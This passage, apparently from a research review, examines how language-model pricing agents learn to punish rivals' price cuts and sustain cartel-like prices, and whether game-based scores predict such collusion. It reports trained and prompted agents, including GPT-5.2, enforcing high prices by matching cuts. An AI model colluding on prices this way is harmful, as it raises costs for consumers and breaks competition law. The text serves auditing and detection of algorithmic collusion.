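4. Compare B's prices in the two copies. If B charges 1.63 in the copy where A cheated and 1.81 in the other, it has matched the cut in full, which scores 1. If it charges 1.81 in both, it scores 0.
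5. Compare A's profits in the two copies, with a discount factor of 0.95.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so without the shared random numbers, B's price might differ between the copies for reasons unrelated to the cut. To check this, Tran and Yu ran pairs of copies in which no agent cheated. Models they ran on their own computers gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of cases. OpenAI's models, which they accessed over the internet, did so in only 23% to 45%, so results for those models are noisier.

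A score above 0 is not enough to show enforcement, because at a price of 1.81, a firm that maximises current profit would match about 43% of a 10% cut. B's response has to exceed that baseline, and the cut has to lose money for A. A loss alone isn't enough either, because a firm that already charges roughly the Nash price loses money by going lower even if its rival does nothing.

Tran and Yu checked the test on agents whose behaviour they knew in advance. They told Qwen3-8B to hold the monopoly price and to answer any cut with one period at the Nash price. The test detected this punishment, with a score of 1.72 and a loss for the cheater. They also tested agents that they had told or trained to care only about the current period, to show what a response looks like without strategy. Finally, they multiplied all prices and costs by ten. This leaves the strategic situation unchanged, so an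 agent that understands the market should charge ten times as much. If its price instead shifts relative to the Nash and monopoly prices, the agent is probably following a rule about particular numbers.

The test would miss agents that punish only repeated cheating, since they wouldn't respond to a single cut. B could also see A's price in all of the pricing tests, and being able to see prices mattered a good deal in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

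### Equal profits, but only one pair enforces them

Most of Tran and Yu's results concern Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model that they trained by reinforcement learning. The model sets prices in many short sessions, and the training makes it more likely to repeat choices that earned more than average, counting later profits as well as immediate ones. Before training, it typically charged 8.60 for a product that costs 1 to make and earned about an eighth of the Nash profit.

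They trained copies of this model against different partners. One partner was another copy of the model. Another played tit-for-tat by charging whatever the model had charged the period before. A third was a scripted cheater, which normally charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. After training, Tran and Yu paired each agent with a copy of itself and ran the test. Gains are in units of one period's Nash profit, and the last row shows the first of nine training runs:

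| Trained against | Price with its own copy | Profit relative to Nash | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows | Cheater's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0% | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| The cheater | 2.00 | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

The agents in the last two rows charge the same price and earn almost the same profit, close to the most a cartel could earn. But a rival can safely undercut the tit-for-tat-trained agent, while the first cheater-trained agent responds strongly enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable.

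The training partners explain the difference. Tit-for-tat matches a price cut one period later, so the model learned not to cut. But tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model never had to respond to a cut and didn't learn to deter others. The cheater often cut its price and usually went back to the monopoly price afterwards. A model that copied the cheater's last price would therefore often undercut it and win customers, so the model learned to copy as a way to exploit the cheater. It copies price rises as reliably as cuts. This habit protected a high price only when the model played a copy of itself.

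Tran and Yu also put one agent of each kind in the same market, where both charged 2.00. When the tit-for-tat-trained agent cheated, the other matched the cut and the cheater lost 0.49. The cheater-trained agent gained 0.40 when it cheated, because the other did not respond. The test can therefore show which agent in a pair punishes price cuts.

This enforcement was unreliable. Seven of the nine runs against the cheater produced agents that charged 2.00 with their own copies, but a 10% price cut lost money in only four of those seven, and only narrowly in two of the four. In the other two of the nine runs, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed. With so few runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Three runs with a different training algorithm all produced enforcement, though one result failed to replicate. Three of nine runs with other small models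 also produced enforcement.

The agents also did not deter small cuts. The price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price of 1.925, so if A cuts by 5% to 1.90 and B matches it, both firms earn slightly more than before. Cuts of 20%, however, lost money in all seven pairs that held the high price.

The high price was also not very robust to changes in the prompt. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34", most of the trained agents opened at exactly 1.34, and many then stayed there. A firm that reworded its agent's instructions could end the collusion without noticing.

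### The price war that no language model discovered

Matching the scripted cheater's price cuts did not stop it from cheating. It stopped for ten periods only if the model started a price war, by responding with a price at least 0.1 below both the cheater's price and the Nash price. Each such response cost the model about a quarter of a period's Nash profit, but responding this way to every cheat would have earned it about 5% more overall than matching.

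None of Tran and Yu's language-model runs learned this without help, because the models almost never tried a price war and training can only reinforce what a model tries. Each of the nine runs fought between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 chances. The reward didn't come too late for the training to register, since early in a session a single price war was worth about one period's Nash profit more than matching the rival's price. A model that copies its rival can find the price it needs in the market history, but the prompt doesn't show what price to charge in a war.

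Q-learners, which start by trying every price at random, did learn to use the price war regularly in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With a similar amount of experience, they learned it in only one of 50 runs.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a cheat with a price war during training. Agents in all four runs learned to start price wars, and by the end the model chose one in 30% to 58% of its own responses. But in three of the runs, the agents fought only in situations like those in training, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. At 2.00, the price where they settled, they went back to matching cuts. The agents in the fourth run also fought cuts from 2.00, and a 10% cut cost the cheater more than two periods' Nash profit.

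A retaliation test at one price may therefore be a poor guide to what the same agent does at another. How far this extends to larger models is uncertain. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a large firm would probably use. Size alone may not make a model more likely to try the price war, since untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried it no more often. But a model that can reason about its rival's incentives does not need to discover a price war by chance.

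### GPT-5.2 matches cuts but seldom reaches a cartel price

Tran and Yu also tested nine models that were prompted but not specially trained for the market. Only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, enforced. It was released in December 2025 and has since been superseded. Tran and Yu ran it at high reasoning effort with the instructions and planning files that Fish and colleagues had used.

GPT-5.2 matched 101% of a 10% price cut, against a baseline of 37%. When Tran and Yu told it that only the current period counted, it matched 45% of the cut, about what ordinary competition would produce. Its plans often contained an explicit rule, such as "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)".

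To test whether GPT-5.2 was only applying its own written rule, Tran and Yu rebuilt one of the high-price sessions with the same history and plans, changing only the sentence about the goal. The model now followed cuts by 40%, although its plan was still to match them. So GPT-5.2 seems to have matched cuts because its original goal gave weight to the future. This is the closest any of the language models came to strategic retaliation without an instruction to retaliate, but the comparison rests on four forced cuts in a single session.

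Being able to retaliate didn't reliably get GPT-5.2 to a high price. Of its eight sessions:

- two settled at cartel-like prices, 1.81 and 1.87, with profits about 1.5 times the Nash level
- one settled at about 2.56, so far above the monopoly price that the firms earned less than they would have by competing
- two settled at prices only a little above Nash
- one had the two firms charging very different prices
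- two were still falling when the session ended.

Average profit was 1.14 times the Nash level, but not significantly above it. Agents that can enforce a high price may still have trouble agreeing on one without talking.

The other prompted models mostly followed rules that took little account of their rival. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, barely responded to its rival's price cuts. With a production cost of 1, its average price was 85% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price, which looks like near-perfect collusion. With a cost of 10 and everything else scaled in proportion, its price was slightly below Nash. Qwen3-32B followed cuts by a little more than the baseline, but it did nearly the same when told to ignore the future, so it doesn't look like a real exception.

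### What happens after the first response

So far the results concern retaliation. Whether prices recover afterwards is a separate question, and it also affects whether the retaliation deters anyone.

Take two agents that charge 2.00, and suppose A cuts to 1.80 for one period. A gains 0.39 of a period's Nash profit. In the next period, A is back at 2.00. If B now charges 1.80, A loses 0.43. The total depends on how the firms go on from there:

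| What happens after A's cut | A's total gain over nine periods (δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|
| B never responds | +0.39 |
| B matches for one period, then both charge 2.00 | −0.02 |
| B matches, then both stay at 1.80 | −0.18 |
| B matches, A matches B's cut, and they keep taking turns | +0.20 |

These totals follow from the demand formula, and Tran and Yu's agents produced all four. The tit-for-tat-trained agents behaved as in the first row, and the first cheater-trained pair lost 0.18, as in the third row. In the four pairs that enforced their price, 77% to 100% of the cut remained eight periods later, and neither firm led the price back up. Two firms charging 1.80 earn only 2% less than two firms charging 2.00, but these small losses add up and make the cut unprofitable.

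The last row shows the pattern that tit-for-tat players fall into when one of them defects, in which they take turns undercutting each other. It occurred in the three pairs that held the high price but failed the test. The total is positive partly because the test stops after nine periods, which include five good ones for the cheater and only four bad ones. If the turn-taking continued forever, the cheater would lose 0.18 at the same discount factor. A longer test might therefore have counted more than four of the nine runs as enforcing.

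Returning to high prices too quickly can make punishment too weak to deter cheating. Tran and Yu trained the first cheater-trained agent further against a copy of itself. It still charged 2.00 and matched a cut at once, but now only 10% of the cut remained after eight periods, and cheating became slightly profitable (+0.08), as the theory predicts.

Failing to return to high prices can be just as damaging when the low price was an accident. In the ninth run against the cheater, the copies started at 2.00, but occasionally one of them charged its cost of 1.00 for no apparent reason. They took turns charging that price, then both stuck to it. In 22 of 40 sessions, they earned almost nothing for most of the second half. Either ignoring the stray price or raising their prices again after responding to it would have prevented this.

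GPT-5.2 punished price cuts and then returned to high prices in one of its two cartel-like sessions. In that session, where the price was 1.81, the rival matched every forced cut, and in five of six tests both firms were back at their old price one period later. One period of matching is enough to make a cut unprofitable at 1.81 because that price is closer to the Nash price than 2.00 is. The cheater gains only 0.18 from a 10% cut and loses 0.42, after discounting, from one matched period. At 2.00, the same response would barely offset the cheater's gain. In the other session, at 1.87, part of the cut lasted for six periods.

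In the session that settled above the monopoly price, one of GPT-5.2's plans included a condition for forgiveness. The plan was to match a significant cut, then return to the usual price once the rival had kept its price up for two consecutive rounds. This keeps the firm from raising its price again too soon, but it is slower than the response at 1.81.

### Recovery after cooperation breaks down

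In these tests, the cheating agent cut its price once and was then free to raise it again immediately, so returning to high prices was about as easy as possible. It should be harder after a long period of low prices, because one agent has to raise its price first and lose customers until the other follows.

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) observed some spells of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. Their agents, based on OpenAI's GPT5-mini, chose among four prices for 50 rounds. Some agents started with a record of earlier play against a different partner, and some also had a sentence of strategic advice in their prompt. Luo and colleagues selected six of these combinations and played them against each other.

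Most agents behaved much like grim trigger, but one was better at restoring cooperation. It had a record of earlier games against tit-for-tat and a prompt suggesting that it predict the other firm's strategy and choose the best response. Even after a long period of competition, it kept trying high prices until play gradually shifted back towards cooperation, though this worked with only some partners.

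The most successful agent earned an average of 37% of the difference between the Nash and monopoly profits across all six opponents. The next best earned 26%, and the other four earned between 11% and 15%. But an agent that keeps offering high prices can be exploited, and the agent with no record and no advice exploited this one. Luo and colleagues had placed the successful agent among those that collude well with a familiar partner but do badly against an opponent that plays the best response to them. Its readiness to restore cooperation made it profitable in this group, but might make it a poor choice against tougher rivals.

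The cause of the recovery is also hard to identify, because the successful agent differed from most of the others in both its record and its advice. With only four prices to choose from, agents can return to a common high price much more easily than they could in a real market.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives a more controlled example. Two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro chose how much to produce in a market where lower output raises the price. Both started at the Nash quantity of 5, but their joint profit was highest at 3.75 each. One cut to 4 in the second round without any assurance that the other would follow, and by the fifth round both were producing 3.75.

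The researchers then took control of one agent. In round 6 they made it produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The other agent raised its output to 5. In round 7 they made the cheater produce only 2.5, which they call an apology, and the other agent went back to 3.75.

Against a partner producing 3.75, the cheater would earn 28.1 by cooperating, about 3.5 more by producing 5.625, and about 6.3 less by apologizing with an output of 2.5. The victim earned more during the apology than it did from ordinary cooperation. This is the type of punishment van Damme showed can survive renegotiation. The agent accepted the apology immediately and did not continue to retaliate.

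However, the researchers scripted both the betrayal and the apology, so the run doesn't show that a language model would offer to make amends after cheating. The retaliation may not have been spontaneous either, because in a sample prompt for another game in the same paper, Yao and colleagues told the agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them. The apology also more than made up for the offence, so we can't tell from this single run whether the agent would have forgiven a cheater that simply went back to producing 3.75.

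## Would scores from game tests predict which agents can collude?

To find out, researchers would have to score a range of models on detection, retaliation and forgiveness in games, then put the same models into markets and force one firm at a time to cut its price. The scores would be useful if high-scoring models made price cuts unprofitable more often than low-scoring ones. The study would need many models, because a correlation of 0.5 across 25 models would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75.

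No published study appears to have tested whether agents' scores in games predict whether they collude in markets. Combining game scores from one paper with market results from another is a poor substitute, because the papers mostly test different models under different prompts. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) had four language models set prices in a market with four firms. Only two of them, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, also played in Affonso's games, and two models are too few to establish a correlation.

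GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate in the games did not predict that it would undercut rivals in Lee's market. It cooperated only 1.5% of the time in the games, but when all four firms in the market ran on it, they charged an average of 2.62, far above the monopoly price of 2.05.

### Models that seldom answered a price cut

Lee used a four-firm version of the pricing game from the first section, with a Nash price of 1.33. The firms could see each other's prices, and each market ran 20 times for 200 periods. The first two columns of results are for markets in which every firm ran on the same model:

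| Model | Average price | Profit index | Cuts its price after a rival undercuts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 31% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 30% |

(The last column covers periods 31 to 200 and includes mixed markets. GPT-5 Nano's profit index is negative mainly because its prices drove customers away.)

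The two models that responded to undercuts least often made the most profit. With four models, chance would produce this pattern one time in six. The last column is also a doubtful measure of retaliation, because an undercut could be as small as a cent, and an ordinary competitor would also lower its price in response.

Prices depended heavily on the models' opening prices. Gemini firms always opened at 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50, and after about 30 periods both rarely changed their prices. Scores for detection, retaliation and forgiveness would not measure this effect.

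Lee didn't force any price cuts, so we can't tell in which of these markets the other firms would have punished a large one. Small cuts could be profitable. When two Gemini firms shared a market with two DeepSeek firms, the DeepSeek firms charged about six cents less than the Gemini firms and earned more, by just over a quarter of the difference between the Nash and monopoly profits.

### A measure that tracks profit across 1,800 pairs

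Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, looked for signs of collusion in the rules that pricing programs follow. Their programs remember only the last period's prices. For each possible pair of prices, Eschenbaum and Meylahn recorded what the two programs would charge next. The resulting map, which they call a strategy graph, shows how the programs return to their usual prices from any other pair.

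With only two prices, the map is small enough to write out:

| Last period's prices | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger | Always Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monopoly | Both monopoly | Both monopoly | Both Nash |
| One of each | Both Nash | Both Nash | Both Nash |
| Both Nash | Both monopoly | Both Nash | Both Nash |

After a price cut, firms playing win-stay, lose-shift charge the Nash price for one period and then return to the monopoly price, so every route back passes through the same punishment. Firms that always charge the Nash price return to it in one step from any pair of prices. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measured this kind of bottleneck by finding the price pair that the most routes pass through and counting how many price pairs have a route through it.

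The experiment involved training 1,800 pairs of Q-learners with 15 possible prices and discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95. Across all pairs, the bottleneck measure had a correlation of 0.67 with the profit index. The correlation was 0.06 at a discount factor of 0.1, where the learners rarely sustained high prices. At 0.95 it was 0.73, so the bottleneck measure accounted for about half of the variation in profit.

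This is good evidence that how programs punish and return is related to how much they earn. But the bottleneck measure and the profits came from the same pairs in the same market, so the result doesn't show that a score from a different game would predict profits as well. The study also didn't measure whether cheating would have been profitable.

The measure misses grim trigger because most of that strategy's map leads to the Nash price and so looks like competition. Q-learners almost never learned such strategies, but most of the language-model strategies in Luo and colleagues' pricing experiments resembled grim trigger.

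A language model's map would also be hard to draw. With two firms, 15 prices each and one period of memory, there are 225 price pairs to check. With three periods of memory, there are more than 11 million histories, and Lee's agents saw 20 periods.

### What game scores have predicted so far

The study with the most similar design is about teamwork. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) scored 41 open models in six cooperation games. They then had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports. Each team ran on one of these models and shared a budget. Running all six games took 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one science task.

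Game behaviour was related to report quality even after the researchers controlled for model size and general benchmark scores. In one game, players take resources from a common pool to improve their own work, and one poor contribution can ruin the group's output. Models that took more from the pool wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports.

Other results were less consistent. In a game where the lowest effort determines everyone's payoff, models that put in more effort wrote more accurate but less complete reports. Taking more from a shared resource predicted higher quality when players couldn't punish each other, and lower quality when they could. Large opposite effects like these can arise when two scores are closely related, which makes each estimate hard to trust. The analysis also used 11 characteristics of each model, which is a lot for 41 models.

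The game with punishment is the most relevant to cartels, but its score was how much a model took, not whether it punished others.

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel tested prediction more directly by observing each of seven models in five to ten scenarios, then forecasting its behaviour in scenarios they had held back. The forecasts explained 51% of the variation on average, which suggests that models have fairly stable strategic tendencies. However, both sets of scenarios were game-theoretic, and predicting behaviour in a market from behaviour in games is a bigger step.

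A game score would also have to predict collusion better than general capability does. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of a model could help each other at no cost to themselves. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was only 0.16. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, while its more capable relative o3 achieved only 17%. But with only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so capability may still matter a good deal.

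### Putting the components into the incentive condition

A prediction could instead come from theory, by measuring each component separately and calculating whether a price cut would pay. In the earlier example with noisy signals, a firm earns 10 from colluding and 15 from cheating, so cheating doesn't pay if δ(h − f)(V − W) is at least 5. Solving the equations for V and W gives

expected cost of cheating = δ(h − f)LA / (1 + δfA), where A = (1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ)

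L is the profit a firm loses in each period of punishment, T is the number of those periods, and A is the present value of losing 1 in each of them. False alarms appear in the denominator because they make collusion less valuable, so a cheater has less to lose.

Take four agents, each playing a copy of itself that sees the same signal. The discount factor is 0.9 and all four have a false-alarm rate of 10%:

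| Agent | h | L | T | Cost of cheating, noisy signals | Cost of cheating, visible prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good detector | 0.6 | 4 | Permanent | 9.47 | 36.00 |
| Poor detector | 0.3 | 4 | Permanent | 3.79 | 36.00 |
| Quick forgiver | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 3.92 | 9.76 |
| Mild punisher | 0.6 | 2 | Permanent | 4.74 | 18.00 |

In a prisoner's dilemma with visible moves, all four agents would defect right after every defection and score 100% for retaliation. In a market with noisy signals, only the good detector makes a cheater lose more than the 5 it gains. The poor detector punishes just as harshly, but its h − f is 0.2 instead of 0.5. In a market with visible prices, all four agents deter cheating. The retaliation score therefore doesn't help rank them in either market.

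Researchers could measure the missing numbers with better game tests. To measure T, they could have an opponent defect once and then respond to the agent's punishment as a real rival would. Measuring L would take a game with more than two moves, and measuring h and f would take a signal as noisy as the target market's. The discount factor also matters, and *EconEvals (2025)*, a set of economic tests for language models, includes separate tests of patience and of collusiveness in pricing, so researchers could compare the same models on both.

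Nobody appears to have checked whether numbers measured this way correctly predict which agents can collude in a market. The formula assumes that an agent punishes the same way in the game and the market, and that its rival understands what the punishment is for. It also doesn't predict whether the agents will reach a high price, which GPT-5.2 often failed to do even though it could enforce one. If researchers have to measure the numbers in the target market itself, they could skip the formula and force a price cut there.

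### When every model retaliates

Retaliation scores are often too close together to rank models. Six of the eight models in the earlier table of Affonso's results retaliated after more than 90% of defections. Suppose prices are visible and two agents punish permanently, one after 95.5% of cheats and the other after 99.7%. In the running example, the expected cost of cheating is 34.4 against the first and 35.9 against the second, and anything above 5 is enough to deter cheating. We can therefore learn almost nothing from such a small difference about which agent is better at colluding.

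A prisoner's dilemma offers only one way to retaliate, so it also makes the mild punisher in the table look as harsh as the others.

Whether a price cut loses money also depends on its size. In Tran and Yu's nine runs against a cheater, a 10% cut lost money in four, while the most profitable one-period cut, about 16%, lost money in seven. A researcher testing whether game scores predict enforcement therefore has to choose which price cuts to count, and that choice could change the result.

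### Scores that move with the prompt

A score can't predict much if it changes whenever someone rewrites the prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models the same strategic persona in different formats and had them play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the persona in a plain format and 23% with it in a descriptive one. The largest gap between any two formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

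Other changes mattered less. Presenting the history as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics, had a clear effect only on GPT-5.2, of about 6 points. These results are cooperation rates, so they don't directly show how much retaliation or forgiveness scores would change.

The effect of a prompt can depend on the opponent. Changing the persona format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents, but by 75 points against its own copy. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the shift was smaller against a copy. A test against fixed opponents could therefore understate or overstate how much a new prompt would change a market.

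In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) added a one-sentence reminder that maximising the payoff in one round may not give the highest total. Without the reminder, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B often worked out the expected payoff from a single round and concluded that it should defect. With it, the gap between the model's cooperation with generous and exploitative opponents grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. The model's cooperation already fell sharply after an opponent exploited it, and this hardly changed. Retaliation may therefore be more stable than other parts of reciprocity, at least in this model. The reminder didn't help a Llama model that had no special training in reasoning.

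Za and colleagues found that models from different families can respond in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational, so a single correction for the prompt wouldn't work for every model.

Unstable scores limit how well a test can predict collusion. If models' scores under two equally reasonable prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the expected correlation between either set of scores and any market outcome can't be higher than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Averaging scores over five such prompts would raise the limit to about 0.91. For a particular firm, it would make more sense to test the model with the prompt the firm uses.

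### Scores for one agent, outcomes for a group

Even a stable score describes only one agent, while an agent's ability to collude depends on its partners. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek firms had an average profit index of 0.24 in a market with only DeepSeek firms. In mixed markets, their index was 0.87 when their rivals were two Gemini firms, 0.39 when they were two Claude firms and 0.12 when each of the four firms ran on a different model. No single score for DeepSeek could predict all of these results, though they measure profit rather than enforcement.

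One firm can also prevent the others from settling on a price. Only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT-5 Nano settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

Whether agents collude depends on their instructions as well as their model. Keppo and colleagues told one pricing agent to value future profits and its rival, which ran on the same model, to value only current profits. In one run, the patient agent kept its price at 1.65 to avoid a price war while its rival charged around 1.60. Prices had averaged 1.80 when both agents were patient.

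In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's study, as in the earlier rematching experiment, Q-learners did badly with new partners, and their average profit index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. Language models may cope better because they can read the price history and adapt. Lee found no significant difference in profit between mixed and single-model markets overall, although the market with four different models did worse than the average single-model market.

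Results from cooperation games also suggest that an agent that cooperates well with one partner may not do so with another. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that repeated play was drastically less effective at getting models to cooperate when their partners varied. Contracts that let players pay each other, and mediators that could act for them, worked better. An ordinary prisoner's dilemma includes neither, so it could underestimate the ability to collude of agents that can pay each other, as members of the citric acid cartel did.

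In principle, the incentive condition can be applied to pairs. For A and B to collude, each agent's punishment has to deter the other from cheating, so collusion depends on the weaker enforcer. Researchers could score agents individually and use the lower of the two predicted penalties for cheating for each pair. If this worked, it would save a lot of testing, because 25 models form 325 possible pairs, including each model paired with a copy of itself.

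### Why game scores might still work

Games and markets share an incentive logic. In the prisoner's dilemma from Axelrod's tournament, grim trigger deters defection if δ is at least 0.5. In the two-firm pricing game from the first section, it deters even the most profitable price cut if δ is at least about 0.4. So if an agent plays grim trigger in both settings and can see its rival's moves, a threat that deters defection in Axelrod's game will also deter price cuts in that market.

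Cooperation can be easier to enforce in the market than in the game. Claude Sonnet 4's one-round punishment is too short to deter a persistent defector in Axelrod's game. In the pricing game, the same rule would make repeated undercutting unprofitable if δ is above roughly 0.65, because a price cut gains less relative to the loss from one period of punishment. A researcher who relied on the result from Axelrod's game would wrongly conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't enforce a high price. The researcher could avoid this error by applying the punishment rule to the market's profits, provided that the model followed the same rule there.

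There is some reason to think that game scores would predict which language models can collude. GPT-5.2 responded differently to price cuts depending on whether it was instructed to give weight to the future, and GPT-4 charged more when it expressed concern about a price war in its plans. If agents set prices by thinking about how rivals will respond, their scores in a game that tests the same thinking should tell us something about how they behave in markets.

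Agents that follow habits are harder to predict. Q-learners punished in the pricing game but not in the noisy trading market, so a test in one would have given the wrong answer for the other. Game scores also can't identify agents that charge high prices by mistake, but such mistakes may become rarer. On the hardest pricing tasks in *EconEvals*, where a single seller must adapt to changing demand, scores rose by about 18 percentage points a year across models released between May 2024 and November 2025.

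More capable models might behave more consistently across games and markets, because they would work out the right response from the profits in each. But if they all do this correctly, they will get similar scores. A game test could then show that a whole generation of models can enforce a high price, but not which of them is most likely to do it.
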